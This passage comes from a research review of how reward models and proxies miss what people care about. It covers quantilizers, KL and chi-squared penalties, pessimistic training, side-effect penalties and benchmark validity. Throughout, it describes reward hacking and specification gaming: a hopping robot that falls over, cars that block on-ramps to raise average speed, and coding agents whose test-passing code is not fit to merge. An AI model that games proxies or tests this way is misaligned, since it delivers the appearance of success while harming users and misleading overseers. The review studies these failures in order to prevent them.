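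But annotator disagreement accounts for only part of the effect. When Singha removed parts of the method, trap visits on a smaller grid were 16.2 for the standard algorithm, 9 with discounting for annotator disagreement only, 4 with discounting for model disagreement only, and about 0 with both.

It is less clear that the agent learned the intended task. On the smaller grid, its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for the maximum of 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. Singha says the agent learned to reach the goal, and reports an observed return of 9.1, which would fit that. But 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1, while Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns.

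Singha warns that real annotators have biases that random noise doesn't capture, and that the method would preserve discriminatory preferences if the feedback consistently contained them. If all annotators overlook a consideration, the method would preserve that omission too.

### When a minority of annotators notices

Lowering rewards where annotators disagree can help if some raters express the missing consideration. Suppose 15% of raters deduct the full 5 points for the address, and individual ratings otherwise scatter with a standard deviation of 1. Reply A's average falls to 7.25, still above B's 7, but the standard deviation of its ratings rises to about 2.05, while B's stays at 1. If we ignore disagreement among models, Singha's formula gives A a score of 2.4 and B a score of 3.5, so it picks the right reply.

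The formula would treat any other controversial reply the same way. In the Pell Grant example, a reply that mentions the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but most lose a little and a minority gain a lot. The standard deviation is 8.4, so the discounted score is only 0.34, and a bland reply that gives everyone 0.5 points would beat it. The disagreement comes from the students whose needs the developers overlooked, so discounting makes the omission worse. Developers therefore need to find out why annotators disagree before they penalize disagreement.

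### Guarding against rewards that no model predicts

Some methods let an adversary choose rewards that no member of an ensemble predicts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) measures changes by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the rewards move. Lowering Reply A's reward from 8 to 3 counts as a change of 5, even if the reward model assigns 3 zero probability. For each prompt, the method guards against all rewards whose differences from the learned ones sum to at most δ over all possible replies.

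They minimize the worst-case regret, the difference between the policy's reward and that of the best policy in hindsight. In the two-reply example with δ = 5, a policy that always chooses A could have a regret of 4, because A might be worth 3 while B is worth 7. A policy that always chooses B could have a regret of 6, because A might be worth 13. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and its regret is at most 2.4. Its average true quality is 4.6, compared with 3 for always choosing A.

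The method achieves this improvement even though it has no information about privacy. But the set of rewards is symmetric, so it allows A to be underrated as easily as overrated. Raising δ brings B's share closer to 50% but never above it, so the method can hedge against a wrong ranking but cannot correct it.

A more traditional approach maximizes the worst-case reward instead of minimizing regret. In this example, it would choose each reply half the time for any δ above 1, giving an average true quality of 5. Wang and colleagues prove that their regret method does at least as well if the learned rewards rank the replies correctly, but here the ranking is wrong and the worst-case approach does better.

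Developers set δ, and Wang and colleagues suggest they generate replies to a small set of prompts, score them with both the training reward model and a stronger one, and use the difference as an initial estimate. They can then increase δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the stronger model also learned from ratings of helpfulness alone, the two models' scores for A and B may match, giving an initial δ near zero. The policy always chooses A when δ is at most 1.

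They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate reward model. The reward model used in training agreed with this evaluator on 85.7% of pairs.

| Method | Highest improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret method with a growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
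| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary training, but Eisenstein and colleagues had found that ensembles helped, so the results seem to depend on the setup. These figures show each method at the point in training when the evaluator scored it highest, and developers without a trustworthy evaluator wouldn't know when to stop. Since the evaluator is itself a reward model, the experiment tests protection against errors that the two models don't share.

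### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. This works because, under a KL penalty, the reward determines how much the best policy changes each reply's probability relative to the reference policy. We can therefore work backwards from a policy's probabilities to the reward differences they imply. DPO can still overfit to noise in the comparisons, so *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pessimistic version.

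One method divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. The combined policy scores each reply by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction that puts the probabilities on a common scale. It therefore favours replies to which every policy gives a reasonable probability, and the rewards it guards against are the ones these policies imply.

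The theoretical version also evaluates each policy cautiously on pairs with few comparisons. If one reply won 3 of 4 comparisons against another, ordinary estimation puts its reward 1.10 higher. The cautious estimate adds two losses, so the lead falls to 0. With 300 wins out of 400, the cautious lead is 1.08. The caution nearly disappears when there is plenty of data, as it should for statistical uncertainty. In the two-reply example, the method therefore comes to assign high confidence to A.

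Barla and colleagues prove that their policy approaches the performance of any policy whose replies the data covers well. Their upper bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. But they define the true reward as the one that generated the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, so if the labels reflect only helpfulness, the theorem guarantees good performance only on helpfulness.

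The number of policies depends on how confident developers want to be that the combined estimate is pessimistic. For one prompt with two possible replies and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives 16 policies. In practice, the researchers tuned the number, and two or three worked well. With more policies, each had less data and performance could fall.

On an automated benchmark, the method's answers beat those of the initial model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two rival methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while the pessimistic version levelled off, which is good evidence that pessimism reduces overfitting. However, the benchmark would detect an omitted consideration only if its judge took it into account.

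### When pessimism does help against a gap

Pessimism can protect against a specification gap when the gap involves unfamiliar outputs. Suppose replies with home addresses were rare in the training data, so the five reward models disagree about A, scoring it 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11. The mean is still 8. With β = 0.5, the exact formula now gives A an effective reward of 5.8, while B stays at 6.6, so the policy is more likely to produce B.

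The reward models still don't measure privacy, and their scores differ only on how helpful an unusual reply is. If the developers respond by collecting thousands of helpfulness ratings for replies with addresses, the scores will converge on 8 and A will win again. More data of the same kind removes the protection that uncertainty provided, while privacy is still missing from the reward.

There is some reason to expect gaps and unfamiliarity to coincide. Liu and colleagues point out that optimization can move a policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. If raters never saw a certain kind of bad reply, they had no chance to object to it. Developers can then penalize unfamiliarity directly, without waiting for an ensemble to disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal representation of each reply and measures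 how far it lies from the replies of the fine-tuned model at the start of reinforcement learning:

distance = √((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v))

h represents the new reply, v is a reference point, and Σ describes how the original replies vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the original replies varied little. For example, one number in the representation might be 1 for a reply that contains an address, with a reference value of 0. The distance is then 10 if the original replies had a standard deviation of 0.1 on that number, but only 2 if it was 0.5. Privacy violations that were common in the original replies would therefore get a smaller penalty than rare ones.

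Ensembles may be poor at detecting unfamiliar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that the uncertainty of an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to its errors. Using that uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attribute this partly to how similar the ensemble's members were.

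Caution in one stage of training may also fail to make the next stage safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines models that first learn from a fixed dataset and then train on their own outputs. In these experiments, keeping the model closer to its reference policy in the first stage amplified later reward hacking caused by unfamiliar outputs, contrary to the common assumption that it makes the second stage safer. The finding concerns the first stage, so it doesn't rule out penalizing unfamiliar outputs while the policy is producing them.

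Developers can check how well pessimism would work for a consideration they already know about, such as privacy. They could train an ensemble on ratings that ignore privacy, ask separate reviewers to mark replies that violate it, and compare the ensemble's uncertainty on those replies with its uncertainty on similar acceptable ones. A penalty for uncertainty can discourage the violations only if the ensemble is more uncertain about them. Even if it is, developers can't assume the same would be true for a consideration nobody has thought of.

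## Limiting optimization without a model of the error

Penalties for uncertainty fail when the reward model assigns low uncertainty to the replies it overrates. The methods in this section limit how hard a system optimizes the proxy, or how far the system may move from behaviour that people already trust. Neither kind of limit requires knowing where the proxy is wrong.

### Why optimization makes an omission worse

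*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective is at its minimum there. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective. That would raise its score, so the state wouldn't be final.

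Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts with high content diversity and community well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
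|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, then leaves people worse off than at the start. An evaluation at the midpoint would have shown gains on both measures.

An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. The result holds for any optimization algorithm and any incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it includes.

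Even a proxy that omits nothing can fail badly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study rewards that give some credit to steps that are useful only for what they lead to. Suppose an agent waits about 100 turns for an opportunity, takes a preparatory step worth −1, and then reaches a goal worth 20. If the proxy values the step at 1, repeating it forever earns 1 per turn, while going on to the goal earns about 0.2 per turn. The agent therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per turn, the worst possible result.

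### Two remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, if the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly. This is safe but can prevent improvement. In the example, the system would stay at 16 because it couldn't improve revenue and engagement without taking resources from diversity and well-being.

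Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. At the start, those are revenue and engagement, which give 0.5 per unit, compared with 0.07 for the other two. When all four attributes reach 5, they give equal utility per unit, and the person should stop the system, at a true utility of 20.

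This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the best guarantee against that is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But the first requires a robot that can avoid affecting attributes nobody has listed, and the second requires a person who notices which attributes are running low.

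### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

Quantilizers limit optimization more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer chooses a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

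The safety guarantee follows from one fact: restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ P(action) × cost ≤ Σ (base probability / q) × cost = (expected cost of the base) / q

With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the expected cost is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the costly actions are in the top 1% by proxy score. If the cost is unrelated to the proxy, the expected cost stays at 0.001.

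The designer only has to believe that the base distribution's average harm is small enough to stay acceptable when multiplied by 1/q, and doesn't have to identify the harm or give it a probability. Suppose a base chatbot gives out a home address, as in Reply A, once in 1,000 replies. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 10% of the time, even if those replies are the most helpful, while a maximizer might do so every time. But if the base chatbot gives out addresses in half of its replies, the bound is useless.

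Picking the best of n sampled replies has a similar bound. A reply can be picked only if it is among the n, so its probability is at most n times its base level. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any method that keeps every possible cost within 1/q times its base level. If the entire cost comes from one action, this limit caps that action's probability at 1/q times its base level. Any action could be the costly one, so the cap applies to all of them. A method then scores highest by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

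### Where the quantilizer's guarantee weakens

The bound applies to one decision at a time. Suppose the base chatbot reveals a street in one reply and the town in the next, each with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, so it reveals both in one conversation in a million. Quantilizing each reply separately with q = 0.01 could raise this to 1 in 100, a 10,000-fold increase. Quantilizing whole conversations would limit it to 1 in 10,000, but the system would have to generate and rank whole conversations.

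The guarantee also weakens when the omitted consideration can be good as well as bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true performance as the proxy plus an unknown implicit reward. If that reward averages at least −k in human demonstrations and never exceeds c, then

true performance ≥ quantilizer's average proxy score − (k + (1 − q)c) / q

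With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the last term is 0.1 if c = 0 and 99.1 if c = 1. Demonstrations may be harmless on average only because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, only imitating the demonstrations carries any guarantee.

Carey tested the method on three tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a standard learning algorithm made it fall over. Quantilizers had better true performance than the optimizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the q = 0.01 quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The pinball quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the best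 human recordings. They may have had too little to learn from, since the best eighth of the 380 recordings is fewer than 50 games.

### The KL penalty as a limit

The KL penalty also keeps a policy close to a trusted starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives Reply A once in 1,000 times and Reply B otherwise, and A's reward is higher by 1. The trained policy gives A 0.27% of the time for β = 1, 13% for β = 0.2 and 96% for β = 0.1. A stays rare under a strong penalty only because it was rare to begin with. If the reference policy gave A half the time, the trained policy would give it 73% of the time for β = 1.

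If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies no reply's probability by more than e^(R/β). The penalty therefore gives a guarantee like a quantilizer's. Without a bound on the reward, this guarantee can disappear.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while their KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but rarely produces an output with an extremely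 high proxy reward.

Suppose a policy adds about 10 to its average reward by scoring above t with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence this requires.

| Score t | Probability of exceeding it | KL if the reference tail is 1/t³ | KL if the reference tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the error has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain while barely diverging from the reference policy, by favoring rarer and more extreme errors. Its true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's.

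The result for light tails is more encouraging. If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, developers can raise it without limit by relaxing the penalty. But independence is a strong assumption, and a specification gap will often violate it. In the two-reply example, the address both makes Reply A more helpful and causes the error. The weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of utility isn't enough. In one counterexample, only mediocre outcomes have any error, so they get the highest scores however hard the system optimizes.

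Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. These results are fairly good evidence that the two models don't have the heavy-tail problem, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Since the errors probably aren't independent of utility, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

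### Correlated proxies and a stronger penalty

Developers usually choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want in ordinary conditions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalize this by calling a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0, measured over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes among human drivers. But a policy trained to maximize average speed makes self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

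They prove a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy, with both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved from the base. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has to move to χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement.

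Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio between new and old probabilities, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. The difference matters most for rare behaviour. A policy that samples evenly from the top 1% of the base policy's outputs has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. The next table shows the highest frequency a harmful behaviour could reach under each limit.

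| Limit | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 32% | 1% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 | 75% | 38% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also base the penalty on occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each situation, so it can miss large changes in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the base policy's, yet patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

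Two of the tests contain real specification gaps. The proxy for pandemic policy omits the political damage that restrictions cause, and the proxy for diabetes treatment gives the cost of insulin more weight than patients' health. The chatbot test uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better.

| Training | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot |
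|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but on the pandemic task, the chi-squared penalty achieved only about a ninth of the improvement from training on the true reward, because staying close to the base policy also rules out most of the good changes. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which developers who don't know the gap can't do.

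The required strength depends on r, which developers can't measure without the true reward either. Suppose helpfulness varies with a standard deviation of 1, and privacy violations occur independently of helpfulness and lower the true reward by 5 points. If violations occur in 0.1% of the base policy's replies, r is about 0.99. If they occur in half, r is about 0.37 and the guarantee is much harder to satisfy. A developer who has overlooked privacy would think r is 1 in both cases and use no penalty.

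Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter limit, 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the first example above. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In a second version, they assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version did best when that assumption held, but lost much of its advantage when the evaluation included features absent from training. The correlation also doesn't constrain the true reward in situations that the base policy never reaches, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

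### What recent training recipes do with the KL term

*ARMOR* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the standard defence against over-optimization, but many recent recipes for reasoning models omit it. *MiMo* (2025) reports that training stayed stable without it. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimization. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also follows this practice, while *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in memory.

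These projects rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Such rewards leave less room for the errors of a learned reward model, so dropping the penalty is reasonable if correctness is all that matters. But a correct answer can still be unreadable or reveal private information, and without the penalty there is less to keep readability and privacy near their original levels.

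*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite result, that training collapsed without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. But its penalty measured distance from the recent version of the policy that generated the training data. This stabilizes training but doesn't keep the policy near a trusted starting point, because many small steps can still take it far away.

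Even a strong KL penalty gives more protection against new harmful behavior than against the loss of useful behavior. The usual version, reverse KL, grows when the policy does things that the reference policy rarely did, while forward KL grows when the policy stops doing things that the reference policy often did. *ARMOR* found that increasing the usual penalty sharply reduced reverse KL but was much less effective at limiting forward KL. For example, if the reference chatbot mentions the Pell Grant in 10% of its replies to college applicants and training reduces this to zero, the reverse KL can be as low as 0.11, while the forward KL is infinite.

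### Penalizing side effects

Side-effect penalties are meant to make an agent act like the robot that leaves unmentioned attributes alone. They penalize an action based on how much it changes the agent's options, so designers don't have to list what matters.

*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalizing an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been in a baseline. Suppose half of all possible states contain an intact vase. If the agent breaks the vase and can't repair it, those states become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5, ignoring discounting for distance.

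The choice of baseline strongly affects the agent's behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as eating their lunch. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not intervened. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

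Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use the same kind of baseline but measure how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

penalty = Σ |value attainable for goal i after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

If breaking a vase lowers the attainable value of one auxiliary goal from 10 to 0, the penalty increases by 10. Taking a master key that raises another goal from 4 to 9 adds 5, so the method also discourages an agent from gaining power it doesn't need. The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what people value. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a game based on Conway's Game of Life, with a modest reduction in performance.

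Both methods have an adjustable penalty. If it is too strong, the agent does nothing, and if it is too weak, the side effects return. Both methods also penalize useful changes, since an agent can't demolish a condemned building without making some states unreachable.

In the two-reply example, neither method is likely to help. Giving out the address doesn't reduce what the chatbot can do next, and if the model of the world contains only the conversation, both replies change it in similar ways. A penalty would detect the harm only if that model included the colleague's options or who knows the address. By design, the penalties don't cover harm from inaction, such as a chatbot never mentioning the Pell Grant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain difficult to robustly avoid impact on a large and unknown set of attributes.

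### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes a mentor's behaviour as the baseline. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It collects the most probable ones until their total probability passes a threshold, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across these models. A higher threshold includes more unlikely models and makes the agent more cautious. At any step, the agent may also hand the decision to the mentor, who could be a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

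The method protects against events that have never happened before. A model might fit all past observations yet predict the lowest possible reward forever after such an event. If the agent's set of models includes this one and the threshold is high enough, the agent avoids the event, even if its designers never described it. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events with a probability as high as the designers choose. They also prove that its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

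Pessimism makes the agent explore less, so it learns about new actions mostly by watching the mentor and may often need help early on. The agent is also an idealization, because no computer could evaluate every plan under so many models.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions that have a precedent. If the mentor has given out a home address even once, the agent may do so whenever that earns more reward. The separate guarantee that the agent will match the mentor applies to the reward the agent observes. If that reward comes from helpfulness ratings, the agent could match the mentor's helpfulness while giving out addresses far more often than the mentor did.

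## Reading evaluation results: sampling error and untested qualities

A limit on optimization leaves some harm possible, so developers also test a trained system before they release it. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample, and its error bar shows how much the score might change with a different sample. The error bar doesn't cover qualities that the scoring rule leaves out.

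### What an error bar covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of s is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, its score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

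The score depends on which questions came up and on the randomness in the model's answers. Miller separates the two:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

Asking every question K times divides the variance from randomness in the model's answers by K, but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the first variance is 1/6 and the second is 1/12. Unlimited repeats would then remove two-thirds of the total variance, and only adding new questions can reduce the rest.

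*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to predict how a chatbot will do with new users needs generalized accuracy, but even that covers only questions similar to those in the test.

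Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34, about what 1,000 independent questions would give.

The usual formula is least reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracy in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval.

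### The rule of three

The formula fails completely when a model makes no mistakes, because s(1 − s) is then zero and the error bar vanishes. But a system with a low failure rate could easily get through a test without failing. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure.

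The limit applies only to the kind of failure the test scored and the kind of prompt it sampled. The next table shows what the same 1,000 clean trials establish about different failures.

| Failure | Relevant independent trials | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scored failure, on prompts like those tested | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| The same, if the test used 100 prompts ten times each and a prompt's answers always pass or fail together | 100 | 3% |
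| Scored failure, on a type of prompt that made up 1% of the test | 10 | 26% |
| Scored failure, on a type of prompt absent from the test | 0 | 100% |
| Failure that nobody scored | 0 | 100% |

In the two-reply example, suppose the developers test their chatbot on 1,000 requests for contact details and count only unhelpful replies as failures. All 1,000 replies are helpful, but 20 of them give out a home address. The developers can correctly report that fewer than 0.3% of such replies are unhelpful. If they run 10,000 trials, the limit falls to 0.03%, while the number of replies with addresses grows to about 200.

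### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of personality, which nobody can measure directly. They use the word "construct" for what a test is meant to measure, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about that construct. Part of construct validity is content validity, which is how well the tasks represent all the important aspects of the construct. A test of "chatbot quality" that scores only helpfulness has poor content validity, however many prompts it contains.

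*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews how well language-model benchmarks deal with this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then examined each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring rules and claims.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" covers, for example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended construct, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The experts' judgments were somewhat subjective, since two experts who coded the same paper agreed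 only moderately.

Evaluations built from easily available tasks can unintentionally leave out part of what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME problems would narrow the error bar but still leave that ability untested.

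A test can also be valid for one claim but not another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they want more clarity when people interpret the scores as "logical reasoning". *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) therefore asks evaluators to state their claim before gathering evidence for its validity.

Some researchers look for evidence of validity in the scores themselves. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks for the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and the correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). These checks can expose a mislabeled benchmark. But if five tests all score helpfulness, they may agree closely because they all omit privacy, much as model judges can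 share an error. A separate privacy test could reveal the omission, but someone would first have to think of testing privacy.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Software is a good case for measuring the effect of untested qualities, because projects already have a stricter standard than most benchmarks. Contributors to an open-source program submit changes as pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main code. Coding benchmarks usually run automated tests instead, which check what the code does but not whether other people can read and maintain it.

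METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave the tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests written for the original human solution 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

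| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests had better core functionality, but their other problems seemed little different from those of submissions that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original maintainers to do the tasks themselves.

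Under the exact version of the rule of three, finding no mergeable submissions out of 15 in this study is compatible with a true merge rate of up to 18%. For the four submissions that passed the tests, the upper limit is 53%. The study is therefore strong evidence that the tests left out things that matter, but the sample is too small to estimate closely how often they matter.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides a better estimate. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

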